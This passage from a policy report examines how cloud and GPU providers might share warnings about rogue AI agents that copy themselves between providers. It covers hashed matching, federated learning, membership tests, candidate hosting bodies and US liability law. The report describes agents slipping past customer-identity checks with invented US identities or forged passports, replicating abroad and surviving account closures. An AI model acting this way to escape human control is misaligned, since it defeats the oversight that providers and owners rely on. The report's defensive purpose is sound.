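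Mixing facts and inference can also make weak evidence look stronger. Provider B might repeat Provider A's conclusion to Provider C, which might then count one warning as two independent ones. The source field is meant to prevent this. If Provider B passes the message on with permission, it should keep the original reference number and list its own observations separately. If Provider A later changes its mind about the agent, the others can drop the inference and keep the facts.

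Compute providers generally have no SARs to keep secret, so they can state what they infer more openly than banks can, as long as they label it as inference.

The account-holder field affects what the recipient should do. If Mr Doyle is also a customer of Provider B and the message names him only as the subject, Provider B may close his account and take his shop offline. If Provider B knows he is probably a victim, it can warn him and reset his login instead. The sender should have to choose "probable victim", "probably a false identity", "probably involved" or "unknown", because the recipient might assume guilt if the field were blank.

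Contract terms can't settle this question, because a customer may owe money for the actions of an agent it didn't control. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI company whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

The signature and the directory protect against forgery. A critic of emergency shutdown powers told Computer Weekly that attackers might fake a shutdown order. A forged message could similarly take a competitor's customer offline, so Provider B should check the signature and call the number in the directory, never one supplied in the message.

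### Comparing data without handing it over

Named messages work when Provider A knows which members to warn. If it doesn't, it may want to ask every member whether they have seen the same email address or login key, without revealing Mr Doyle's details to companies that have no record of him.

Hashed matching is the simplest way to do this. A hash function always turns the same text into the same fixed-length string, and nobody can run the function backwards. Provider A sends the hash of an email address, and the other members hash their own customers' addresses and look for a match. Only a member that finds a match needs to ask for the full message.

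The method fails if the agent changes the detail even slightly, because one different character produces a completely different hash. It also offers weak protection for anything a recipient can guess. IPv4, the older and still common version of the internet's addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a fast computer can hash them all and find the match. Many cryptocurrency wallet addresses are public, so a recipient can hash those too.

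Members can add a secret key to the hash to keep outsiders from doing this, but any member with the key still can. Private set intersection, a more elaborate technique, lets two companies learn which entries they have in common without exchanging lists that either could keep testing guesses against. A dishonest member could still fill its own list with guesses. A match also shows only that two records contain the same detail. If the agent stole Mr Doyle's email address, his legitimate accounts will match as well.

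Federated learning looks for similar behaviour instead of identical details. Kelly and Saade recommend it for their consortium. A central server sends every member the same detection model, and each member trains it on its own past cases of abuse. The members return only the adjusted weights, which the server combines and sends out again. One common method takes an average weighted by the number of cases:

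*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the set of weights from provider *k*, *n*ₖ is its number of cases and *n* is the total. A small host can benefit from a large cloud's experience without seeing the cloud's customer records. Kelly and Saade cite a study of harmful web addresses in which participants improved their detection by an average of 8% to 15%.

Training a model to detect rogue agents is harder because there are no confirmed examples. Providers could train on staged cases, but a real agent might behave differently. Providers also record different data in different formats, so they would first need to agree on common definitions. If one cloud supplied 9,000 of 10,000 cases, its weights would make up 90% of the average, and the model might learn mainly what abuse looks like on that cloud.

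A malicious member could poison the model by training its copy on false cases, perhaps to make a competitor's customers look suspicious. The weights can also leak information about the training data. Members can add random noise to hide individual customers, but this may make the model less accurate. They can also encrypt their updates so that the server combines them without reading them, but this makes poisoned updates harder to spot.

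The finished model may produce a score without the reasons for it. An analyst can use a high score to decide which account to examine, but before naming the customer in a message, the analyst still has to find facts that another provider can check.

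## Deciding who may join and who runs the scheme

Provider A could send Mr Doyle's details to Provider B because both were in the members' directory. Somebody has to decide which companies the directory includes. If the entry test is too easy, a criminal with a website and a few rented servers can join as a "hosting company" and collect other companies' customer details. The small hosts that an agent might try next will stay out if the test is too hard.

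FinCEN has little to decide about which financial firms may share information under Section 314(b). Every eligible firm already has to run an anti-money-laundering programme, so FinCEN can check what type of firm an applicant is without judging its competence or honesty.

A firm with an anti-money-laundering programme has staff who look for suspicious customers, records they can search, and a supervisor who can punish the firm for misusing what it learns. Some programmes are poor, but a bank that receives a 314(b) request at least knows that the sender has these in place.

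Compute providers have no equivalent programme. The US government came closest to requiring one in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule on rented infrastructure.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The rule goes back to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021. The order targets foreign hackers who rent American servers to make their traffic look domestic. It called for rules that would make providers verify foreign customers' identities, keep records and limit some foreigners' access. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, published a draft three years later.

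The draft covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning servers, storage and networks that customers rent over the internet. It would require US providers and their foreign resellers to set up a "customer identification program" for their foreign customers, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The draft also included a duty from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 concerning foreigners who train large AI models on US machines.

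The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification requirement after finding that its measures against abuse were good enough. The draft called these measures an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. In deciding, the Secretary would consider whether the provider belonged to a consortium that developed ways to share and analyse data while protecting privacy. The exemption would not cover the duty on AI training.

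Requiring members of a sharing scheme to have an approved deterrence programme would be closer to the bank test than requiring an identification programme. Kelly and Saade point out that customer identification happens mainly when an account opens, whereas know your customer (KYC) duties last for the life of the account. A provider that had only checked its foreign customers' passports might not notice that an intruder had taken over Mr Doyle's account. A provider with an approved deterrence programme should have people watching for such takeovers, and a government department would have reviewed its procedures.

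Neither test was available when Kelly and Saade wrote, and there is no sign that either is now. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order but left his own 2021 order in place, so the identification requirement kept its main legal basis. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm alert, describes the Bureau as relatively inactive on export controls for most of Trump's first year and a half back in office, though the Bureau had signalled more activity to come. In December 2026 it remained unclear whether the Commerce Department still intended to finish the cloud rule, so compute providers should plan a scheme that works without it.

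### The arguments over customer identification

The government wants identity records partly so that investigators have a verified name to pursue after an attacker has dropped the account. The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy had the more ambitious aim of making it harder for attackers to get American infrastructure at all. It also said that every provider must make reasonable attempts to prevent abuse. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg add that other industries already have similar know-your-customer requirements.

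Cloud companies told a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which reported in 2023, that they expected strict KYC to be extremely burdensome and to prevent little abuse. They also thought it would irritate US allies, because the allies' citizens would face checks that Americans would not.

The Institute for Security and Technology also objected, in its comments on the draft, that an attacker could pay an American to open the account, or invent an American and sign up from a US internet address. The provider might then trust the account more than it should. The Institute thought the checks would merely inconvenience hackers working for a foreign state.

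The cost argument comes from the companies that would have to pay, and Kelly and Saade give no figure for the cost. The argument about evasion is stronger, especially for rogue agents. An agent has no nationality, so it can claim to live in Ohio, and a rule about foreign customers would then never require it to show a document.

Checking every customer would close that gap and remove the allies' complaint, but it would cost more, and a capable agent might still pass with forged documents. Even then, the checks could help a sharing scheme, because a forged passport is much harder to replace than a made-up email address. If an agent has to use the same forged passport at several companies, those companies can compare it.

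### The consortium that Kelly and Saade proposed

A February 2025 report from the Institute for Security and Technology describes the consortium that the draft rule mentioned only briefly. For the report, Kelly and Saade spent a year consulting a working group drawn mostly from IaaS providers, with one expert on customer checks in finance. Government officials who knew the attackers' methods joined one discussion. The report is the closest existing design for a scheme among compute providers, although it deals with human hackers, not rogue agents.

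Microsoft, which owns one of the largest cloud services, paid for part of the project. Several providers in the working group had drafted a list of best practices before the study began, and Kelly and Saade adopted it with some changes. Like the providers, they prefer a consortium to compulsory identity checks. They present this as their independent conclusion, and the evasion argument is sound regardless of who funded the project. But a government that used the list to decide which providers to exempt should have someone else review it first.

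Kelly and Saade propose that the consortium start with US providers of every size that fall under the rule. Large, reputable foreign providers would come next, followed by prominent US cybersecurity companies. The consortium would admit non-profit organisations only case by case. Kelly and Saade want members that see attackers' activity first-hand and, ideally, can do something about it.

Government agencies are in the outermost circle, as contacts and not as standing members. Kelly and Saade give several reasons:

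- The public might take the consortium for a government surveillance programme.
- A court might treat a provider as an agent of the government, which could bring in the constitutional limits on searches that normally bind only the state.
- The Electronic Communications Privacy Act and other privacy laws restrict what providers may give to the government.

They recommend a routine way to pass tips about abuse in both directions, along with briefings. They also advise against letting an agency host the consortium. FS-ISAC has a similar policy of keeping regulators out of its members' channels.

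This seems right for messages that name customers, but a scheme for compute providers would need its own rule on when to call the police. Banks that share a suspicion must also consider filing a report with FinCEN, so serious cases reach the government anyway, but compute providers have no such duty.

Kelly and Saade would build the consortium in three stages, which they call crawl, walk and run. In the crawl stage, providers form a working group under a charter, compare their methods and set up a simple way to exchange warning signs. In the walk stage, they test technology, form specialist groups on subjects such as law and engineering, and choose an organisation to host the consortium. The run stage is the formal launch, with shared analysis (including the federated learning described earlier) and joint dealings with government agencies. The host should be a non-profit trade association,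 preferably an existing one because it could start sooner.

The simple exchange in the crawl stage would include private tips from one provider to another, much like a 314(b) message. Providers could also share file hashes at that stage with little risk. They should not share customers' names until every member has signed a contract on confidentiality and permitted uses and their lawyers are satisfied with the legal protection.

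Kelly and Saade also asked the Commerce Department to change the rule. Setting up a consortium takes time, so they wanted the deadline for identity checks suspended while providers made a genuine attempt to form one. They also wanted a fair procedure before the department withdrew an exemption, because a provider that lost one would immediately be in breach of the rule. If consortium membership helps a company keep its exemption, its competitors could likewise do it serious harm by expelling it.

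### A membership test for compute providers

With no regulator to vouch for applicants, the scheme would have to vet them itself. The best practices in Kelly and Saade's report are a useful starting point because they concern a provider's conduct rather than its size. Under these practices, a provider should make it easy for outsiders to report abuse, assess the risk of fraud before giving a new account any machines, keep written procedures for investigating and restricting accounts, and measure whether abuse is falling.

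A size threshold would be simpler but would suit this problem badly. One member of the working group said that attackers spread their work over several clouds and keep it light enough to be hard to detect. A rogue agent trying only to stay running could keep its workload similarly light on a small host.

For the channel that carries customers' names, a workable test might require each applicant to have:

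- a verified legal identity, known owners and evidence that it really rents computing power to others
- an abuse desk that answers other members at any hour
- login, billing and network records that it keeps for at least 90 days and can search
- the technical means and the contractual right to suspend an account
- written rules on which employees may send and read messages that name customers

The scheme's staff or an outside auditor would check these points when a company applies and again each year. They could also send a practice message about a dummy account to see whether the applicant finds it. This would test the whole procedure, and a good result would be harder to fake than a policy document.

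Checking the owners matters more for compute providers than for banks, because founding a bank takes money, time and a regulator's approval, whereas a reseller may need little more than a website and an account with a large cloud. Criminals could set up a reseller to learn what the members know, and a capable agent might manage it too. The scheme could limit the damage by giving new members only indicators for their first six months and by sending each named message to specific recipients rather than the whole membership.

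The indicator channel can be open to more kinds of company. A security firm may recognise an agent's software but has no hosting account to close, so it needs file hashes and descriptions of behaviour more than names. An AI developer that sells access to its models over the internet can cut off an agent that depends on them, which is a reason to let it receive some named messages too.

### Resellers, small hosts and foreign companies

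A reseller knows the customer while the owner of the machines sees the activity, so neither has all the information a member needs. Kelly and Saade suggest that the larger company could run the checks for its resellers as a service, though they do not examine the risks of reseller arrangements in detail.

Suppose the address in Provider A's message about Mr Doyle belongs to a reseller that rents its machines from Provider B. Provider B can find the server but does not know which of the reseller's customers is renting it. If the reseller is a member, Provider A can include it among the recipients, and the reseller can look up the customer. If the reseller is not a member, Provider B can either give Mr Doyle's details to a company that has not promised to protect them or suspend the server without knowing whose work that will interrupt.

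Large providers could avoid this by writing the scheme's rules into their reseller contracts, which would bind resellers even if they never joined the scheme themselves. Under the best practices, providers should already monitor whether resellers follow the terms of service, tell them when a customer is abusing the service, and hold them responsible if the abuse continues. A further clause could require the reseller to identify a customer's account within a set time and keep the warning confidential.

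Small GPU hosts may not have enough staff to run an abuse desk at night. Commerce's draft rule expected the consortium to give smaller providers tools and expertise, and Kelly and Saade supported this. Several hosts could pay one security company to answer messages for them, under the same confidentiality terms. Membership fees could depend on revenue, as FS-ISAC's do. A host that could not manage even this could still receive indicators.

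Some hosts will never choose to meet the test. Kelly and Saade mention "bulletproof" hosts, which knowingly tolerate abuse. Conway's marketplace, which advertises that it does not check identities, would also fail. The scheme should turn such companies away, since they would learn about other members' suspicions and probably not act on them.

Section 314(b) mostly leaves out foreign institutions. A compute scheme has more reason to include foreign providers, because a copy of an agent can move to another country in minutes. The Institute for Security and Technology thought providers in like-minded states might join, such as those in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance and the European Union. In Palisade Research's experiment, however, one agent reached India, which belongs to neither group.

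A fairer rule would apply the same test to companies everywhere and add two requirements for foreign ones. A foreign applicant would have to show that its country's law allows it to receive and act on the messages, and say whether its government could demand copies. Each member could then decide whether to send a name to that country. Until members have worked out those rules, foreign companies could join for indicators only.

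### Four possible hosts

Kelly and Saade preferred using an existing organisation to creating a new one. Four bodies or proposals are plausible candidates, though none was designed for sharing suspicions about named customers.

| Host | Who belongs | What they share | Operating in December 2026? | Could it carry customers' names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Not yet settled | Threats to the security of AI | No sign of a launch | Perhaps, depending on its rules |
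| ANCHOR-CI | Infrastructure operators, trade associations and government bodies | Threats, vulnerabilities and advice to the government | CISA set up the framework in July 2026 | Poorly suited |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | AI developers, cloud companies, users of AI and researchers | Incidents and near misses involving AI | No, only a draft | Only in part |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of the most advanced models | Risks and weaknesses of those models | Yes | Not without more members and a new agreement |

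The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The plan split the job between Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and a Commerce Department centre that works on AI standards, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). News searches in late 2026 found no report of a launch.

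CISA's position has also become less certain. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was missing from the administration's new AI task force. Experts told him that the group might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. By contrast, Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, covers a report that proposes making CISA the lead agency for AI companies. Compute providers would therefore have trouble knowing whom to negotiate with.

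They should also take care with the name AI-ISAC, because it refers to both the government's plan and a separate body that a private association runs. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announces the private body.

The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (**ANCHOR-CI**) replaces a forum that the administration had closed more than a year earlier. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes four types of council, covering individual sectors, cross-sector threats, particular industries and regions. CISA appoints the members. According to AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure*, the agency wants private discussions that lead quickly to recommendations.

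A council could help write a definition of a rogue agent or plan for a large outbreak, but it would be a poor place to discuss Mr Doyle. Police and intelligence officers may attend, which Kelly and Saade wanted to avoid. The councils are exempt from the law that opens advisory committees' meetings to the public, but a commentary in CyberScoop points out that people can still request the councils' records under the Freedom of Information Act.

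The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closest in subject. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others wrote the draft for the Open Secure AI Alliance, and Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments on it in August. The draft models SAFE on NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents. The alliance had more than 120 members that summer and was still growing in October, when GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced that GitLab had joined. News searches from September onwards found no sign that SAFE had launched.

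Members would have to report an AI system that broke into someone else's computers, exposed confidential information or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it lacked permission. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, a member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days where appropriate, and explain its repairs within 90 days. The duty would apply whether or not anyone intended the incident, which makes it well suited to rogue agents.

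But the draft assumes that somebody was operating the agent and can hand over its prompts and logs. A rogue agent has no accountable operator, and its compute provider may have seen only network traffic. The duty to warn affected organisations might cover Provider A's message, since Provider B received the suspected copy, but it is unclear whether it would cover a warning to a company the agent had not yet reached. SAFE also has no safe harbor for members that report, and it would admit government agencies as observers with no control over the scheme. It might be a good source of indicators and lessons for a compute scheme if messages containing names were kept elsewhere.

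**Frontier Model Forum.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities in advanced models. The Forum has two advantages over the other candidates: its members have already signed a sharing agreement despite being competitors, and three of them run the largest clouds. However, the Forum is for companies that develop advanced models, which a small GPU host does not do. Such a host might also hesitate to send customer details to a body run by its biggest competitors.

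The government's other new project is less relevant. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearing house for software flaws that AI models discover. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports on a group of AI developers and essential services that will exchange the same kind of information. Developers can fix a software flaw without knowing who rents a server, so neither arrangement needs to handle customer names.

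### A government register or a member-owned body

The two bank schemes differ in who runs them. Under 314(b), a government bureau keeps the register and writes the rules, and banks then send messages directly to one another. FS-ISAC's members own the organisation, which admits them, runs the platforms and checks the reports.

A government register costs little and treats competitors alike, because no large company can use a board seat to keep out a smaller one. It also has no central file of accusations for a hacker to steal. Registration can carry legal protection, which a private association cannot grant. But no US agency keeps such a register for compute providers, and Congress would probably have to create one. FinCEN's experience also suggests that, with only a register, nobody is responsible for dealing with unanswered requests or for tracking how many messages members send and what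 those messages achieve.

A member-owned body could begin with a contract. The body could set a deadline for replies, test its members and suspend those that leak information. Its weakness is that the companies it supervises also control it. Suppose 3 large cloud companies, 20 medium-sized providers and 200 small hosts join. If each has one vote, the small hosts have about 90% of the votes, although the large companies probably send most of the warnings. If votes depend on fees instead, the large companies may be able to write an entry test that a new competitor cannot pass.

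A mixture of the two models looks best. The members would own a non-profit body that keeps the directory, applies the entry test and audits members, but companies would send messages about customers directly to each other. The body would record only each message's reference number, date and result. If Congress later creates a safe harbor, an agency could take over or approve the directory without rebuilding the rest of the scheme.

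Each of the three size groups could elect the same number of directors, with a few independent directors holding the deciding votes. The body's employees, rather than its board, should decide on applications. A rejected company should get written reasons and be able to appeal to someone who doesn't work for a competitor. Members would need to renew each year, but with reminders and a short grace period so that a missed form doesn't cut off a provider in the middle of a case.

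The members should also pay for the body from the start, given what happened to Soltra's free software. A rule that no company may supply more than a fifth of the budget would force the large cloud companies to share the cost with others and let the scheme survive if one of them left.

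## Protecting providers that share from lawsuits

A customer whom a provider mistakes for a rogue agent might sue. Suppose Provider A warns Provider B that an agent has copied itself from Mr Doyle's account, and Provider B suspends the account that received the file. That account belongs to a university laboratory, which loses a week's work. The university could accuse Provider A of defamation and Provider B of breaking its contract. Mr Doyle could complain that Provider A gave his email address to a competitor after promising in its privacy policy not to.

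These claims might fail, but defending against them costs money, and a provider's lawyers may decide that not sharing is cheaper. Congress removed much of this risk for banks through Section 314(b), and for companies that share information about cyber threats through the 2015 sharing act. Compute providers can use only the 2015 act, which doesn't cover everything they would want to share and was days from expiring in early December 2026.

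### What the 314(b) safe harbor covers

Congress wrote the liability clause broadly. Wolters Kluwer's *Regulations to encourage cooperation*, a manual for compliance staff, quotes it and comments that it protects a bank under "just about any law you can think of". The clause bars claims under federal law, under state constitutions, laws and regulations, and under contracts, including arbitration agreements. A customer therefore can't win damages for a protected message under a privacy statute, defamation law or the account agreement's confidentiality terms. The customer also can't sue the bank for not disclosing that it shared the information.

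FinCEN's rule, as printed in the eCFR, protects a bank from liability "for such sharing" and for failing to give notice of it. The rule separately allows the recipient to use a message when deciding whether to keep an account, but the safe harbor paragraph doesn't mention that decision. In the earlier example, Bank B closed Larch Trading's account after hearing from Bank A. Larch Trading can't recover from Bank A for the message, but it might still sue Bank B for the closure. Bank B could argue that Congress is unlikely to have allowed banks to share suspicions while letting customers sue them for acting on those suspicions. That argument is reasonable, but the text gives it little support. In practice, Bank B would probably rely on an account agreement that lets it close accounts at short notice.

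A bank loses the safe harbor "to the extent" that it fails to register, to check the recipient's registration, or to follow the limits on use and security. That wording suggests a bank that mishandles one message is still protected for the others. The limitation also refers to a failure by the institution seeking protection, so Bank A should keep its safe harbor if Bank B misuses a message that Bank A sent properly.

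The rule doesn't require the suspicion to be correct, and it doesn't mention good faith. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about good faith under a separate law, which protects banks that report suspected crimes to the government. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit required a good-faith suspicion, but in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the Second Circuit found no such requirement in the law's text. A judge could follow either approach under 314(b), but a bank that invented an accusation would struggle to show that it was trying to identify laundering.

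No court has settled these points, because none has tested the 314(b) safe harbor. Stipano, the former bank regulator, also told American Banker that a customer who thinks a bank wrongly disclosed personal information can always sue. The safe harbor gives the bank a defence, but the bank may have to go to court to use it. Customers rarely learn that a bank has shared their names, which may partly explain the lack of cases after more than two decades.

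### Whether guidance can extend the safe harbor to fraud

Clyde & Co explains that FinCEN includes fraud because a bank that suspects fraud may also suspect someone of laundering the proceeds. Das, the former acting director of FinCEN, thinks this reasoning is clear enough for banks to share fraud information proactively. Stipano objects that Congress protected the sharing of suspicions about laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself. The difference matters most when a fraud hasn't produced any money. If a scammer tries and fails to log in to Ms Reed's account, there are no proceeds to launder. FinCEN could reply that the rule covers activity that "may" involve laundering, and that a scammer who succeeds usually has to move the money somewhere. FinCEN has the better argument for a mule account, which exists to move stolen money, but its argument is weaker for the failed login.

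Das accepts that guidance isn't binding in the way a law or regulation is. According to Sidley, the FDIC has endorsed FinCEN's reading. That should reassure banks about their examiners, but it wouldn't stop a customer's lawsuit. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges have had to interpret unclear statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency. A later administration could also change the guidance. FinCEN has rescinded two earlier documents on the scheme's scope, one in 2020 and one in 2026, according to its 314(b) page. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has asked Congress for a clear safe harbor instead.

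Compute providers should ask Congress for legal protection that covers more than hacking. Otherwise, a regulator may later have to interpret the law broadly to protect sharing information about an agent that hasn't hacked anyone.

### The 2015 sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets any private company, in any industry and without registering, share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with another company or the government for a cybersecurity purpose. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) stresses two features that reassured companies: the permission applies "notwithstanding" other laws, and the act overrides state laws that would restrict the sharing.

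The definition of a cyber threat indicator decides how much this is worth. It covers information needed to describe or identify such things as:

- malicious probing of a network
- a way to exploit a security flaw or defeat a security control
- the remote control of hacked machines
- the harm that an incident has caused or could cause

A catch-all also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits disclosing it. A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Congress excluded conduct that only violates consumer terms of service.

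Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information. It must remove anything that it knows identifies a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat, or use software that does this. For a phishing email, for example, the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice say that a company can normally share the sender's address and the malicious link, but should remove the recipients' names.

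If a company follows these rules, a court must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over sharing or receiving the indicator. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) notes that the protection extends to personal information related to a cybersecurity threat. As with 314(b), the protection doesn't cover what the recipient then does to a customer. The law also doesn't require a provider to act on indicators it receives.

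### Lapses and short extensions

The act had a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025. Congress restored the protections on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026. They lapsed again until President Trump signed another extension on February 3. Wiley Rein describes this extension as retroactive to the original expiry, so it should cover indicators that companies shared during the gaps. The extension left the act's definitions and conditions unchanged, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*.

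In September 2026 the House approved another extension as part of a stopgap spending bill that the Senate had already passed (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The president signed the bill on the night of September 2 (Williams, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*, 2026), and the act now expires on December 11, 2026.

That deadline still stood on December 3, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The White House had suggested another stopgap that could run until March 31, but CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers had not agreed on one when they returned from Thanksgiving. A spending deal will continue the 2015 act's protections only if lawmakers include the act in the bill.

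The House version of the annual defense bill includes a longer renewal. Section 1706 would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and 35 business associations have urged Congress to keep the section, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But the Senate failed in July to start debate on its own version of the bill. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in December that some key lawmakers feared the defense bill might not pass for the first time in decades. Negotiators were considering attaching it to the next stopgap.

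Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has stalled separate bills to renew the act. He wants any long renewal to bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). His position will weaken when Republicans lose control of the Senate on January 3, but the committee's senior Democrat, who sponsored two of the renewal bills, is retiring.

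Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing during this period, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. A compute scheme would be one such organisation, and its membership contract should specify what members do if the act lapses. For example, they might keep sharing file hashes and server addresses but withhold anything that could identify a person. Companies keep the act's protection for indicators they shared while it was in force.

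### Customer records and contents

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also limits what companies that store or process data for the public may disclose, and it appears to cover most compute providers. The relevant section, 18 U.S.C. 2702, sets different rules for records about a customer and for the contents of the customer's communications.

The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to give customer records to anyone except a government body, without the customer's consent or a court order. These records include the customer's name, email address, payment details, login times and hours of rental. The Act therefore allows a provider to send a competitor the name on a suspicious account.

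Contents are the substance of what the customer has sent to the machine or created there from that material, such as files, prompts and messages. A provider generally may not disclose contents to anyone unless an exception applies. One exception is the customer's consent. Another applies when the provider must disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, but no general exception covers protecting a competitor's rights or property.

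Provider A's sample message about Mr Doyle mostly avoids the problem. It contains the times commands arrived, the amount of data that left the server and where the data went, all of which are records. The text of the commands and a copy of the disk would probably count as contents. A file hash is harder to classify, because it is calculated from the contents but reveals little to someone who doesn't already have the file. If the file is malware, the 2015 act should allow Provider A to share its hash anyway. Otherwise, Provider A could ask Mr Doyle for consent when it calls him, since he is the customer and probably wants the intruder found.

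The restriction on government bodies affects who can run the scheme. If an agency ran the message platform and could read customers' names, providers would usually need consent, legal process or an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury before posting a message. This is another reason to let members send names directly to one another while the central body keeps only reference numbers.

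The Stored Communications Act lets a provider share records but doesn't protect it from other claims. A customer could still sue for breach of contract, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice.

### Three messages under current law

Suppose Provider A tells other members that a server at a certain IP address is trying to break into its customers' machines. The address helps to identify malicious activity, so it is a cyber threat indicator, and Provider A can share it with every member under the 2015 act. The address can stay in the message even if it can be linked to a person, because it is directly related to the threat. If the act lapses, the Stored Communications Act would still allow Provider A to share the address with private companies, and few attackers would come forward to sue.

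The Stored Communications Act lets Provider A send another company the name and payment details behind an account, but the 2015 act may not protect it from lawsuits for doing so. Mr Doyle is the victim, and Provider B can look for the intruder using the wallet address and login key without knowing Mr Doyle's name. Provider A should therefore remove his name from any message for which it wants the 2015 act's protection. It has a better case for including the name of someone it believes is carrying out the attack. If the agent made up a name that belongs to nobody, the name isn't personal information about a specific individual, but Provider A may not know whether a real person has it.

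Provider A could prepare for this by changing its terms of service. The sharing terms that Kelly and Saade recommend would weaken a customer's claim for breach of contract. They would protect the provider less against claims by someone who never agreed to them, such as a person whose stolen passport the agent used to sign up.

Current law helps providers least when they suspect an agent that has attacked no one. For example, an agent might pay its bills from its own wallet, run on a rented server and seem to have no owner. A provider could argue that an uncontrolled agent able to copy itself "may" go on to break into a system. But running a program without supervision isn't an unauthorised effort to harm a system, so a court could easily reject that argument. Daniel thinks one can make a good case that the act's definitions cover much of what companies need for AI, although his example of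 a gap was distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy.

The combined trigger proposed earlier would help only in some cases, because not every act on its list clearly involves a cybersecurity threat.

| Act on the list | Is it a cybersecurity threat under the 2015 act? |
|---|---|
| Breaking into another computer | Yes |
| Using someone's login without permission | Very probably, because the intruder has gained unauthorised access |
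| Using someone's payment card without permission | Doubtful by itself, since the fraud may harm no computer system |
| Opening an account with a false identity | Doubtful by itself, especially if it only breaks consumer terms |
| Returning after a member has closed an account | Depends on what the customer did before the closure |

MeriTalk's account of Section 1706 doesn't suggest that it would change these answers. The section would define AI and deal with AI that companies use for cybersecurity, which is different from suspecting that a customer is an AI agent.

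Where the 2015 act does not apply, a provider would have to rely on ordinary defences. Truth defeats a defamation claim. Many states also protect good-faith statements between people with a common interest in the subject, but a speaker can lose this protection by acting with malice or telling people who have no need to know. A provider is in a stronger position if it sends the message to a few relevant members and lists the facts separately from its conclusion. For example, it can prove that commands arrived every few seconds for 31 hours, but it may not be able to prove that the customer is a rogue agent.

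### Sharing facts and agreeing to refuse a customer

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can usually choose its own customers, but competitors that agree to refuse a customer may be taking part in a group boycott. A customer that wins an antitrust case can recover three times its losses.

Two Supreme Court cases show how similar lists of names can lead to different results. In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), retailers circulated lists of wholesalers that also sold directly to consumers. The Court inferred that the retailers planned to stop buying from those wholesalers, although the lists contained no such instruction, and found an illegal conspiracy. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), manufacturers shared information about customers who paid late and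 contractors who might be ordering the same cement from several companies to exploit a guaranteed price. The Court found no violation, because the manufacturers were trying to prevent fraud and each decided for itself what to do.

A compute scheme could fit the cement case if members share facts and decide separately. It would be at legal risk if they agreed on the outcome, even for a good reason. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing makers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court held that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying was also illegal.

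The 2015 act draws a similar line. Companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators, or help one another deal with a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. But Congress specified that the act doesn't permit boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or price information. The exemption would protect Provider A if it circulated an attacking server's address, but it wouldn't protect members that agreed to refuse service to whoever rents the server.

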